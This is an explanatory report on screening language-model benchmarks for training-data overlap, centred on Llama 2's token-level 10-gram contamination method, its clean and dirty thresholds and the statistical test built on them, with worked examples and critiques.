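# Screening language-model benchmarks for training-data overlap: 10-gram matching and the clean and dirty thresholds

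## What benchmark contamination is and how overlap checks began

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers that researchers use to compare language models. MMLU consists of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. A model's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right. Developers publish these scores when they release a new model, and readers take them as a measure of ability, which assumes that the items were not in the model's training data.

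However, benchmark items often do reach a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, most of them from the web. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, made up 60 percent of the training mixture for GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens of publicly available data, according to *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways a test set can get into such a collection. The test set's makers may have built it from web text, as with the IMDB film reviews, or someone may share the finished benchmark online, for example on the code-hosting site GitHub.

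A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, usually a word or part of a word. Llama 2's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and breaks every number into single digits, so a year such as 1991 takes at least four tokens. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens or, in older overlap rules, n consecutive words. A text of T words has T − n + 1 n-grams, so the six-word sentence "the cat sat on the mat" has two 5-grams, "the cat sat on the" and "cat sat on the mat". Short n-grams recur throughout English, but long ones seldom recur by chance. A long n-gram found in both a test item and the training data therefore suggests that one text was copied from the other, or both from a third.

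Contamination can raise a model's benchmark score without improving its ability. Suppose a web page in the training data contained a geometry problem and its solution. If the same problem appears in a benchmark, the model may work it out or may complete the remembered text. It earns the same point either way, but only working it out gives any reason to expect success on a new geometry problem. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, say this ambiguity makes such scores hard to interpret. They also find it surprisingly difficult to define a contaminated item, because it is not obvious whether the whole item has to appear word for word, how large a part would be enough if not, or whether one appearance among 1.4 trillion training tokens helps a model at all.

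### Seeing the question and seeing the answer

The effect of contamination depends on which part of a benchmark item the model has seen. Dodge and colleagues distinguish input contamination, where the training data contain only the question or passage, from input-and-label contamination, where they also contain the answer. They searched C4, a large cleaned web crawl, for exact matches, ignoring capitals and punctuation. In QNLI, where the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question, 53.6 percent of the sentences appeared in C4 but only 1.8 percent of the questions did, largely because the sentences come from Wikipedia. In tasks such as summarisation, the expected output is itself a text, which a model can learn to copy if it appears in the training data. They found between 1.87 and 24.88 percent of these target texts in C4, depending on the dataset.

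Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, tested the distinction by training small models of 124 million parameters from scratch. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, a model without deliberate contamination reached an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 9.07. The score rose to 9.78 when the test texts were added to the training data, and to 11.45 when prompts and answers were added too. On SST-2, where the model labels a film review as positive or negative, accuracy rose from 48.3 to 54.9 percent with the texts alone, but only to 51.0 percent with the answers included. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the extra prompt text acted as noise. SST-2 is weak evidence either way, because there are only two labels and all three results are close to chance. In machine translation, Kocyigit, Briakou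 and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, found that a larger model gained up to 30 BLEU points when it had seen source and translation together, but that this gain largely failed to carry over to a fresh test set. The gain was much smaller when the model had seen only one side.

### Removing overlap before training, measuring it afterwards

Researchers can check for overlap before or after training. Before training, they can delete overlapping passages from the training data, which is called decontamination. After training, they can separate the benchmark items that overlap with the training data from those that don't, and compare the model's scores on the two groups. This is called contamination analysis, and it changes how researchers interpret the model's score without changing the model. Many developers do both because decontamination never catches everything.

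Either way, checking for overlap requires the training data, which outsiders rarely have. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang et al., 2024) examined 30 models and found that the developers of five had published overlap statistics and a method. The training data for another four were openly available, so anyone could run the search. For most of the others, the public had no overlap figures.

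GPT-3's developers tried to decontaminate its training data, but this partly failed and they had to fall back on contamination analysis (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). They searched the training data for every 13-gram that also occurred in one of their benchmarks, counting in lowercase words without punctuation. They cut out each match together with a window of 200 characters around it, which split the document into pieces. They discarded pieces shorter than 200 characters, and dropped the whole document if the cuts had produced more than ten pieces. An earlier version had removed whole documents after a single match, which penalised long documents too heavily. An entire book could be removed because a Wikipedia article in a test set quoted one line of it.

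The filter also ignored any 13-gram that occurred in more than ten training documents. Brown and colleagues inspected these and found that most were common cultural phrases, legal boilerplate and similar text that they wanted the model to learn. However, a test question copied on a dozen websites would also stay in the training data, unless the separate removal of near-duplicate documents had already reduced the copies to ten or fewer.

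A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. Brown and colleagues discovered this only after training, when retraining the model would have cost too much. Four language-modelling benchmarks drawn from Wikipedia, and the Children's Book Test, were almost entirely in the training data, so they left results on all five out of the paper.

For the other benchmarks, Brown and colleagues flagged every item that shared at least one n-gram with any training document, then compared GPT-3's score on the unflagged items with its score on the whole benchmark. A lower score on the unflagged items suggests that contamination has inflated the overall score. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, GPT-3 got 82.3 percent of all 1,838 items right, 89.9 percent of the 526 flagged items and 79.3 percent of the remaining 1,312. They suspected that the flagged questions were simply easier,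 rather than memorised, because a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. They could not prove this and marked the result with an asterisk.

Any comparison of this kind is open to the same doubt, because nobody assigns items to the two groups at random, so a difference in scores is only a correlation. GPT-3's score hardly changed on most benchmarks, although the search had flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the benchmarks. Some of this overlap was harmless. For the reading-comprehension sets DROP and SQuAD, for example, the training data contained the passages but not the questions and answers.

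### Matching rules from GPT-2 to GPT-4

Each large model of those years had its own rule for what counted as overlap. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) collects several of these rules, including those for OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's PaLM. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes the rule for GPT-4.

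| Model | Unit | n | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | words | 8 | Share of a test set's 8-grams that also occur in the training data |
| GPT-3 (2020) | words | 8 to 13 | One shared n-gram flags the item |
| PaLM (2022) | words | 8 | At least 70 percent of the item's 8-grams occur in the training data |
| GPT-4 (2023) | characters, without spaces or symbols | 50 | Any one of three random substrings of the item occurs in the training data |

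The GPT-2 overlap figure describes a whole test set, not single items, and it averaged 3.2 percent across common benchmarks. Brown and colleagues recall that GPT-2 did moderately better on the overlapping material, but that there was too little of it to change the reported results much.

For GPT-3, the value of n depended on the benchmark. Brown and colleagues set n to the 5th percentile of item length in words, with a minimum of 8 because shorter runs produced too many accidental matches, and a maximum of 13 to save computing time. Word-scrambling puzzles, whose items are only a few words long, needed a smaller n, usually 2. Some later accounts, such as that of Singh and colleagues, give the GPT-3 lengths in tokens, but Brown and colleagues counted words, and 13 words usually come to more than 13 tokens.

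The rules can disagree about the same item. For example, a 40-word question might share one unbroken run of 13 words with the training data and nothing else. Under the GPT-3 rule, that run is enough to flag the question. The PaLM rule uses 8-grams. The question has 40 − 8 + 1 = 33 of them, and the shared run contains 13 − 8 + 1 = 6, or 18 percent, which is far below the 70 percent threshold. A single run would have to cover 31 of the 40 words for the PaLM rule to flag the question. Under the GPT-4 rule, the result depends on which three 50-character substrings are drawn at random. If the words average five letters, the question has 200 characters and 151 possible substrings of that length. Only 16 of them lie wholly inside the shared run, so three random draws will include at least one of them a little under 30 percent of the time.

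OpenAI acknowledged that its check could miss contaminated items and wrongly flag others. A small difference in wording can hide a match. The search used only the question or context, never the answer, and in some cases it also left out the multiple-choice options, which may add false positives (flagged items that give the model no unfair advantage). The essay *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* calls the method "superficial and sloppy".

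OpenAI concluded from its figures that contamination had very little effect overall. On the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, the check flagged 39 of 100 questions. GPT-4 answered 64.1 percent of these correctly and 83.6 percent of the rest, the reverse of what memorisation would produce. But contaminated questions that the check missed are counted as unflagged and may raise that group's score, so the more questions the check misses, the less reassuring a small difference between the groups is.

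Researchers still use these rules. The contamination audit in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) follows GPT-3's 13-gram search and removes 0.13 percent of the 630 million rows in a training set. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) counts 50-character substrings but takes its cut-offs from Llama 2.

By the time they checked Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues at Meta had found two faults in the earlier rules. The first is that a single match does not show how much of an item the model has seen. A 13-word match flags both a 15-word question that appeared almost complete in the training data and a 400-word reading passage that quotes one well-known sentence. Touvron and colleagues recognised that the rule was deliberately strict, so that the unflagged group could be trusted to be free of contamination. It works reasonably well for that purpose, but the flagged group mixes nearly complete copies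 with stray quotations, which makes its score hard to interpret. Touvron and colleagues regarded PaLM's 70 percent rule as an improvement, although it also gives only a yes or no for each item.

Touvron and colleagues also objected that the earlier rules matched raw text and ignored the format in which a model receives an item during a test. Evaluators usually wrap a question in a prompt, perhaps with the word "Question" in front, letters before the options and "Answer" at the end, and the tokenizer then turns the whole string into tokens. Spaces, line breaks and capital letters can all affect the resulting tokens, but the GPT-3 search discarded these details. Two passages with the same words may therefore reach the model as different tokens. Touvron and colleagues searched the tokenized prompts instead, and they marked individual tokens as contaminated where the earlier rules had flagged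 whole items.

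## How Llama 2 marks contaminated tokens

Touvron and colleagues describe their procedure in a short appendix to the Llama 2 report. It has six steps:

1. Write out each benchmark item as the complete prompt that the model receives in the test.
2. Split the prompt into tokens with the model's tokenizer, and do the same with the training data.
3. Find every run of ten or more tokens in the prompt that also occurs in the training data.
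4. Extend each run past small differences, within limits.
5. Mark every token that lies in at least one of these runs.
6. Divide the number of marked tokens by the number of tokens in the item.

The result is the item's contamination percentage. Number the item's tokens from 1 to T, and write [a, b] for a matched run that goes from token a to token b. If L is the minimum match length, then:

contamination percentage = 100 × (number of tokens that lie in some run [a, b] with b − a + 1 ≥ L) / T

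A token counts once, no matter how many runs cover it or how often those runs occur in the training data. If one document shares tokens 1 to 14 with the item and another shares tokens 10 to 25, the item has 25 marked tokens, not 30. Touvron and colleagues use the percentage of marked tokens to sort items into groups, with cut-offs at 20 and 80 percent.

PaLM's developers counted n-grams, and counting tokens instead gives a different result. The 40-word question with one shared run of 13 words scored 18 percent under PaLM's rule, but about 33 percent of its tokens are marked if its words are of similar length. PaLM's figure is lower because an 8-gram that starts near the end of the run extends past it and doesn't match, even if seven of its eight words are in the training text.

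The appendix is inconsistent about the shortest run that counts. It defines a contaminated token as one in a shared n-gram "longer than 10 tokens", which means 11 or more, but it describes the search as one for "10(+)-skipgrams" and "10-grams". Jiang and colleagues repeat the definition as written, as do Ravaut and colleagues, who also call it a 10-gram method. Singh and colleagues, who programmed their own version, count runs of at least n tokens. Ten or more is the better reading, since the appendix also gives 10 as a minimum match length. The two readings differ only for runs of exactly ten tokens, but this can change how a short item is classified. If a 40-token item's only match is a ten-token run, the item is 25 percent contaminated under one reading and zero under the other, on opposite sides of the 20 percent threshold.

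Touvron and colleagues give no reason for choosing ten tokens. A plausible one comes from *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021), whose software they adapted. Lee and colleagues measured how often runs of different lengths recur in the same dataset. Repeats of fewer than ten tokens were common, and the curve of frequency against length bent at about ten. To delete duplicated passages from training data, Lee and colleagues chose a much stricter threshold of 50 tokens. They had inspected matches of 25 tokens by hand, found no false positives, and doubled the length to be safe.

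### The skipgram budget

A copy of a benchmark item on a web page may differ slightly in format from the prompt that the model receives. To allow for this, Touvron and colleagues give each matched run a "skipgram budget" of four tokens. There are three rules:

- A matched run may differ from the training text in at most four positions.
- None of the differences may fall in the run's first ten tokens.
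- The run may not end on a difference.

Every run therefore begins with ten tokens that match exactly, and the shortest run that can contain a difference has 12 tokens: ten that match, one that differs and one more that matches. Without the third rule, every run could end with up to four unrelated tokens.

The budget is useful when one token replaces another. Suppose a web page labels the four answer options 1 to 4, and the prompt labels them A to D. If the texts are otherwise identical, they differ in four positions, and the run continues through all of them. A changed number may also fit within the budget, since replacing 25 with 31 changes two tokens if each digit is one token.

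Replacing 25 with 139 adds a digit, and therefore a token. Every later token shifts by one place, so a position-by-position comparison fails from there on. Singh and colleagues point out this limit of the budget, which in their version covers substitutions but not insertions. A new run can start after the extra token, but only if another ten tokens match exactly.

### A 40-token item worked by hand

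Suppose one training document contains some version of a 40-token item, and no other document shares ten tokens with the item.

If a training document contains the first 30 tokens of a 40-token sample verbatim, those 30 tokens count as contaminated, and the sample's contamination percentage is 30/40, or 75 percent.

If token 15 is changed in the training copy, the first 14 tokens match, the budget allows the mismatch, and the run continues to token 30. The item again scores 75 percent, or 72.5 percent if the skipped token itself stays unmarked. The budget hardly affects the score here, because without it tokens 1 to 14 and 16 to 30 would form two runs, each long enough to count, and 29 tokens would be marked.

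A change at token 8 lowers the score much more. A match can't have a difference among its first ten tokens, so it can't start at token 1, and tokens 1 to 7 are too few to form a match of their own. The match can therefore start only at token 9, and it covers 22 tokens. The score falls to 55 percent, although the training copy again differs from the original in one token.

Finally, suppose the document contains the whole item, but with tokens 10, 20, 30 and 40 changed by rewording. The two texts agree in 36 of 40 positions, or 90 percent. However, the longest exact run is nine tokens, so no match can start and the contamination percentage is zero. There are only four differences, but the budget applies only after ten tokens in a row have matched.

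If the changes fall on every eleventh token instead, at positions 11, 22 and 33, the first ten tokens match, the budget covers all three differences and the run extends over the whole item. The score is 100 percent, or 92.5 percent if the skipped tokens are not counted. Two almost equally light rewordings therefore score at opposite ends of the scale, because a match must begin with ten identical tokens. A shorter starting run would catch both versions. Meta's next rule, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), counts tokens in any shared 8-gram, which would give the version with every tenth token changed a score of 90 percent.

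### Fragments from different documents

An item can also reach a high percentage without appearing in any one document. Suppose tokens 1 to 10 of the 40-token item occur in a news article, tokens 11 to 20 in a forum post and tokens 21 to 30 in a manual. The formula gives 75 percent, the same as for an exact copy of the first 30 tokens. But the training data never contains these pieces together in the right order, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the item.

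To reduce this problem, Touvron and colleagues repeated the analysis with minimum match lengths of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens. Raising L removes the shorter runs, so an item's contamination percentage can only fall or stay the same. The table gives the percentages for the 40-token item. It counts skipped tokens as marked and includes them in the run's length.

| Training data contain | L = 10 | L = 20 | L = 30 | L = 40 |
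|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1 to 30, exact | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Tokens 1 to 30, token 15 changed | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Tokens 1 to 30, token 8 changed | 55 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokens 1 to 30, an extra token after token 14 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokens 1 to 30, in three separate pieces of ten | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 40 tokens, every tenth changed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 40 tokens, every eleventh changed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

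At L = 20, the three fragments drop out and the exact copy stays, as intended. The skipgram budget also matters more, because without it the copy with token 15 changed would split into runs of 14 and 15 tokens and score zero. The budget does not cover insertions, so the copy with an extra token does score zero. A high L therefore removes some real copies along with the fragments.

An item with fewer than L tokens cannot contain a run of L tokens, so at L = 50 the 40-token item scores zero even if the training data contain all of it word for word.

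For each benchmark whose scores contamination seemed to have raised, Touvron and colleagues reported the largest L at which the effect still appeared, which was 40 for HellaSwag and 50 for MMLU. The published MMLU figures thus depend on runs of at least 50 tokens, although people usually describe the method as 10-gram matching.

Another way to discount fragments is to count only the longest run, as Singh and colleagues propose, which gives 25 percent for the item in three pieces. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which presents a search tool for very large text collections, keeps the 80 percent threshold but applies it to the share of an item's 10-token windows that have a match. *Infini-gram mini* does the same with 50-character substrings. A 40-token item has 31 ten-token windows. If the windows have to match exactly, the copy of the first 30 tokens scores 21 out of 31, or 68 percent, and the three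 fragments score 3 out of 31, or 10 percent. This separates the two cases without a second parameter. But exact matching is also more sensitive to small edits, because one changed token breaks the match in every window that contains it. If token 15 is changed, the copy's score falls from 68 to 35 percent, while Llama 2's rule still gives 75 percent.

### Finding the matches with a suffix array

Llama 2's training data are far too large to compare with each benchmark item one position at a time, so Touvron and colleagues used suffix arrays, a kind of sorted index. A suffix of a text is everything from a given position to the end. A suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes, ordered alphabetically by suffix.

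Lee and colleagues illustrate this with the word "banana". Its suffixes in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". They start at letters 6, 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3, and this list of numbers is the suffix array. Sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. For example, "ana" occurs twice in "banana", and the two suffixes that begin with it, "ana" and "anana", are adjacent.

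The same method works with tokens in place of letters. A program can join all the training documents into one long sequence and sort its suffixes, which groups together all the suffixes that begin with the same ten tokens. To find a particular group, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the group, and repeats. With one entry for each of Llama 2's 2 trillion training tokens, this takes about 41 steps. The program then looks up the ten tokens that start at the next token of the item.

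A program can also read through the sorted list in order and note every pair of neighbours that share a long enough beginning, which is how Lee and colleagues find duplicates. Touvron and colleagues do not say how their version compares benchmark items with the list, but they mention that their computers had effectively no random access to disk. They probably did something closer to reading the list in order, since that does not need random access and looking up entries does.

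Sorting helps only up to the first difference between two texts. Two passages that differ in their third token may be billions of entries apart in the list, even if all their later tokens match. This is probably why Touvron and colleagues allow no differences in the first ten tokens. The program can use an exact run of ten to find the places in the training data worth checking, then compare each with the item token by token and count the differences.

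The index is large and takes a lot of computing to build. Lee and colleagues needed about 1,000 processor-hours for C4, which holds roughly 175 billion tokens. The suffix array took up 1.5 terabytes, and the text had to fit in one machine's memory. Their code cannot divide the work among several machines, according to *DataComp-LM* (2024), which used it to remove duplicates from a web dataset. At eight bytes per token, an array for Llama 2's training data would take up 16 terabytes.

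Touvron and colleagues therefore rewrote the program for a cluster running PySpark, a system that spreads data processing over many computers. It found all the matches and their full lengths in about seven hours, including tokenizing, on an estimated 1,500 processor cores. This was about 10,500 core-hours, ten times what C4 required, for eleven times as many tokens. By 2026 a single large machine could do work of this size. *SoftMatcha 2* reports building an index of 1.4 trillion tokens in 53.8 hours on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Once the index exists, 95 percent of exact searches take no more than 0.34 milliseconds, so checking another benchmark takes little time.

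### Details the appendix leaves open

The appendix omits several details needed to reproduce Llama 2's percentages. One is whether a skipped token counts as marked. In a 40-token item, a 32-token run that includes all four allowed skips gives 80 percent if skipped tokens count and 70 percent if they do not, and only the higher figure makes the item dirty. Another is whether skipped tokens count towards the minimum length L. If they do not, the copy with token 15 changed has a run of 29 tokens and scores zero at L = 30.

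Methods also differ in the direction they extend a match. Touvron and colleagues allow no differences in the first ten tokens, which implies that they extend matches only to the right. Singh and colleagues start from a short exact match and extend it both ways. If it also allowed four differing tokens, their method would extend the match back across a changed token 8 to the beginning of the item, and the score would be 75 percent instead of 55.

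The contents of the prompt can matter more than either of these. Touvron and colleagues search "fully verbalized" items, but do not say whether these include the correct answer or the solved examples that evaluators often put before the question. For multiple-choice benchmarks, Singh and colleagues add the correct option to the prompt before they search. Fixed wording can also distort the percentages. If every prompt in a benchmark opens with the same 12-token instruction, and that instruction occurs in the training data, at least 20 percent of a 60-token item is marked even if nothing in the question matches. A large L excludes such short instructions. In the published MMLU results at L = 50, only 0.02 percent of the tokens in clean items are marked on average, so shared wording cannot have added much.

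## The clean and dirty groups and the test built on them

A contamination percentage describes how much of an item overlaps with the training data, but not whether the overlap helped the model. To find out, Touvron and colleagues sort each benchmark's items into four groups and compare the model's average score on each group with its score on the whole benchmark:

- Clean items have less than 20 percent marked tokens.
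- Not clean items have 20 percent or more.
- Not dirty items have less than 80 percent.
- Dirty items have 80 percent or more.

Every item belongs to two groups, since it is either clean or not clean and either dirty or not dirty. An item with 5 percent marked tokens is clean and not dirty, one with 50 percent is not clean and not dirty, and one with 95 percent is not clean and dirty.

Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may not be representative of the benchmark, so scores can differ for reasons other than contamination. They therefore assume that if contamination has raised a model's score, the model should do worse on the clean items than on the rest of the benchmark, and better on the dirty items than on the rest. They consider either result alone insufficient evidence.

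### The Z statistic

Small groups can score high or low by luck, so Touvron and colleagues compare each group with random samples of the same size. For each group they compute

Z = (group mean − expected mean) / standard error

The expected mean is the average score of such random samples, which equals the score on the whole benchmark. The standard error measures how much the samples' scores typically vary around this mean. It equals σ/√n, where n is the number of items in the group and σ is the standard deviation of the scores on single items. If every answer is right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*).

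For example, the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, correctly answered 65.3 percent of all MMLU humanities questions and 85.8 percent of the 520 dirty ones. The standard error for 520 questions is √(0.653 × 0.347 / 520), or about 2.1 percentage points. The dirty group's score is 20.5 points above the expected 65.3 percent, so Z is about 9.8, which matches the published 9.80.

By the Central Limit Theorem, the averages of large random samples follow a bell curve, and only about 5 percent lie more than two standard errors from the expected mean. Touvron and colleagues conclude that contamination affected a benchmark only if Z is above 2 or below −2 in all four groups. As written, the rule ignores the sign of Z, so a benchmark could also count as affected if its dirty items scored unusually badly. In the published results, every sign is consistent with the assumption.

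### Results for Llama 2

Touvron and colleagues found an effect on HellaSwag and on the humanities part of MMLU, for both the 70B model and the smallest one, with 7 billion parameters (7B). For the 70B model, the effect on the humanities questions was large enough to appear in MMLU as a whole. The groups had these sizes, where L is the minimum match length:

| Benchmark | L | Clean | Not clean | Not dirty | Dirty |
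|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 40 | 7,391 | 2,651 | 9,194 | 848 |
| MMLU-Humanities | 50 | 3,996 | 709 | 4,185 | 520 |
| MMLU-Overall | 50 | 11,862 | 2,180 | 12,506 | 1,536 |

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers in each group, with Z in brackets.

| Benchmark and model | All items | Clean | Not clean | Not dirty | Dirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, 70B | 82.5 | 80.0 (−5.73) | 89.5 (9.56) | 81.6 (−2.27) | 92.2 (7.42) |
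| HellaSwag, 7B | 73.4 | 70.5 (−5.46) | 81.3 (9.17) | 72.4 (−2.06) | 83.7 (6.84) |
| MMLU-Humanities, 70B | 65.3 | 62.2 (−4.08) | 82.7 (9.71) | 62.7 (−3.50) | 85.8 (9.80) |
| MMLU-Humanities, 7B | 42.9 | 40.8 (−2.75) | 54.9 (6.50) | 41.1 (−2.25) | 56.9 (6.49) |
| MMLU-Overall, 70B | 68.9 | 68.0 (−2.00) | 73.5 (4.64) | 67.7 (−2.75) | 78.2 (7.87) |

MMLU-Overall only just passes, with a Z of −2.00 for the clean items. Touvron and colleagues call the effect small because the clean items score only 0.9 points below the whole benchmark. They report that no other benchmark showed an effect at any value of L, but they don't give the figures.

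They also conclude that the 70B model benefited more than the 7B model, as expected of a model with more capacity to memorise. This is clearly true of MMLU-Humanities, where the 70B model scores 23.1 points higher on dirty items than on not dirty ones, and the 7B model scores 15.8 points higher. On HellaSwag, however, the gap is slightly larger for the 7B model, at 11.3 points against 10.6. The 70B model has the higher Z values on HellaSwag only because its score is closer to 100 percent, which makes the standard error smaller.

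### Why the larger group decides

The four conditions are less independent than they seem. Unless credited to another source, the calculations below are original to this report, but they use the Llama 2 report's definitions and published figures.

Suppose a benchmark is split into two groups of n₁ and n₂ items, whose means differ from the benchmark mean by d₁ and d₂. The differences must cancel out over the whole benchmark, so n₁d₁ + n₂d₂ = 0. Since Z₁ = d₁√n₁/σ and Z₂ = d₂√n₂/σ, it follows that

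Z₂ / Z₁ = −√(n₁ / n₂)

The two Z values of a pair therefore always have opposite signs, and the smaller group's Z is always larger in absolute value. For the 70B model on HellaSwag, Z is 9.56 for the 2,651 not clean items and −5.73 for the 7,391 clean items. The ratio of their absolute values is 1.67, which matches the square root of 7,391/2,651.

If the larger group of a pair passes the threshold of 2, the smaller one must pass too, so the four conditions reduce to two, one for each pair. In all the published results, the larger groups are the clean and the not dirty items. The outcome therefore depends on their Z values, not on the large Z values of the dirty items.

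Even the two remaining conditions overlap, because every dirty item is also not clean. On MMLU-Humanities, 520 of the 709 not clean items are dirty. If the dirty items score well, they also raise the not clean average, and the clean items then fall below the benchmark mean. Requiring an effect at both ends of the scale is therefore a weaker safeguard than two separate pieces of evidence would be.

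The test is also much stricter than the threshold of 2 suggests. The published Z values match a standard error for samples drawn with replacement, where the same item can occur more than once, but a real group contains each item only once. The not dirty group on HellaSwag contains 9,194 of the 10,042 items, so its average must be close to the benchmark's, whichever 848 items are missing. If those 848 were chosen at random, Z for the remaining items would typically be about 0.3 in absolute value, not 1. For Z to reach 2, the dirty and not dirty items would have to differ by 6.9 standard errors in an ordinary comparison of two groups.

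As a result, chance alone will almost never produce a positive result on a large benchmark with independent items, but the test can miss real effects. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) avoids this problem with a different design. It removes the contaminated items and compares the new score with the scores after removing the same number of items at random, without replacement. This test is one-sided, so only an unusually large drop counts as evidence of contamination.

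### The smallest effect the test can detect

To pass the test, the larger group's mean must differ from the benchmark mean by more than 2σ/√n. If few items are flagged, n is close to the size of the whole benchmark. The 70B model scored 68.9 percent on MMLU, which has about 14,000 items, so the smallest detectable difference is about 0.8 points. On HumanEval, the model solved 29.9 percent of 164 programming problems, and the smallest detectable difference is about 7 points.

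These figures refer to how much the whole score falls when the flagged items are left out (later called the estimated performance gain). The advantage on the flagged items themselves has to be far larger. For the 70B model's MMLU score to fall by 0.8 points, at least 2.5 percent of the items, or about 350, must be dirty, and at that minimum the model must answer every one of them correctly. With fewer dirty items, the test cannot find an effect, no matter how well the model has memorised them.

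A model that scores 29.9 percent on HumanEval has solved 49 of its 164 problems. Suppose that 15 of the problems were dirty and the other 149 were clean, and that the model solved all 15 dirty problems from memory but only 34 of the clean ones. Without the dirty problems, its score would fall to 22.8 percent, but Z for the remaining problems would be −1.88, and the test would detect no contamination. If 15 problems were removed at random instead, the chance that the model had solved all of them would be less than one in 100 million, so the random-removal test would easily detect this case.

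Touvron and colleagues' negative results thus rule out a large inflation of scores on benchmarks with thousands of items by the kind of overlap that the search can find. On HumanEval, which has far fewer items, such overlap could still have inflated the score by several points.

The bell-curve approximation is also less accurate for small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with known true scores and found that error bars based on the Central Limit Theorem were too narrow. With 100 items, 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend other methods for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. They also warn against relying on a benchmark's total size when it consists of different subtasks, as MMLU does with its 57 subjects.

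A benchmark can also be so contaminated that the groups no longer differ. Singh and colleagues note that their test gives no significant signal when too few or too many items are flagged. Their z-score uses only the clean items and is essentially the same as Llama 2's Z for that group, apart from its sign.

Jiang and colleagues tested the four groups on a small model that they had deliberately contaminated with the questions and answers of an entire test set. On SQuAD, the model's F1 score was 9.92 on the clean items, 11.39 on the not clean items, 11.37 on the not dirty items and 10.21 on the dirty items. It scored lower on the dirty items than on the not dirty ones, although contamination had raised its overall score. They conclude that similar scores across the groups do not show that a model is immune to contamination.

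This was a hard case for the method because the overlap percentages evidently describe the training data before the test set was added. The final training data contained every test item, including those labelled clean, so the model could have memorised any of them. The same problem can arise in practice if a search misses copies of the benchmark. Jiang and colleagues also had to raise the thresholds well above Llama 2's, to 70 and 90 percent for SQuAD, to get groups of similar proportions. They found that the group sizes were very sensitive to this choice.

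### Questions that share a passage

The standard error σ/√n assumes that items are independent, but many benchmarks include several questions about the same text. A model that understands a passage well will probably answer most of the questions about it correctly, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this dependence. On DROP, whose 9,622 questions refer to 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

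Clustering matters even more when researchers sort questions by overlap. If a passage was copied from the web, all the questions about it are likely to have high contamination percentages and end up in the same group. A few easy passages can then raise the group's average score.

In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Llama 2's test to a 1-billion-parameter model they had trained only on instruction-response pairs. On DROP, they found a significant effect with 13-grams, with a Z of −2.53 for the 5,904 clean items and 3.23 for the 3,632 not clean ones. An ordinary comparison of the two groups, without replacement, would give a Z of about 4.1. If clustering triples the standard error, as it did for Miller, Z falls to about 1.4, which is no longer significant. The factor of three comes from a different model, so this estimate is rough, but it shows that shared passages alone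 could explain the result.

### Choosing the match length after seeing the results

Wang and colleagues found no significant effect on DROP with 20-grams, so the outcome can depend on the match length. Touvron and colleagues chose their match length, L, after seeing the results. They tried five values and used the largest that still showed an effect.

Trying several settings normally raises the risk of a false alarm. With five independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23 percent. The risk is much lower here because the five analyses use mostly the same matches and the test is strict. The selection still affects how to read the published numbers. Raising L usually shrinks the dirty group, which makes it harder for the not dirty group to reach a Z of 2. The largest L that passes therefore often passes only narrowly. This may be why the not dirty items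 on HellaSwag have Z values of only −2.27 and −2.06 at L = 40. The evidence may have been stronger at L = 10 or 20, but the appendix does not give the figures for those settings.

The selection also affects which items count as dirty. At L = 50, the clean group contains every item shorter than 50 tokens, including exact copies. Any of these that the model has memorised reduce the measured effect. The test also partly compares long questions with short ones, which may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to contamination.

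### Easy items and memorised items

None of these statistical refinements can show why the dirty items score higher. The dirty items may just be easier. A question about a famous event is more likely to appear on many web pages, and a model is also more likely to know the answer from other texts. In MMLU-Humanities, many history questions quote a long passage from a historical document, which is probably on the web in full. If models find these questions easier than the law and ethics questions in the same group, the dirty items will score higher even if the model has never seen them. This pattern would meet both parts of Touvron and colleagues' assumption, because the clean items would be harder than average and the dirty ones easier.

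Comparing models of different sizes, as Brown and colleagues did for GPT-3, can partly separate memorisation from difficulty. An advantage due to memorisation should be smaller in smaller models, while easy items should be easier for every model. The nearly equal gaps on HellaSwag therefore suggest that at least part of the difference is due to difficulty. The wider gap for the 70B model on MMLU-Humanities fits memorisation better. Neither result is conclusive, because the 7B model may also have memorised some items, and a larger model may have learned more about the subjects of the dirty questions.

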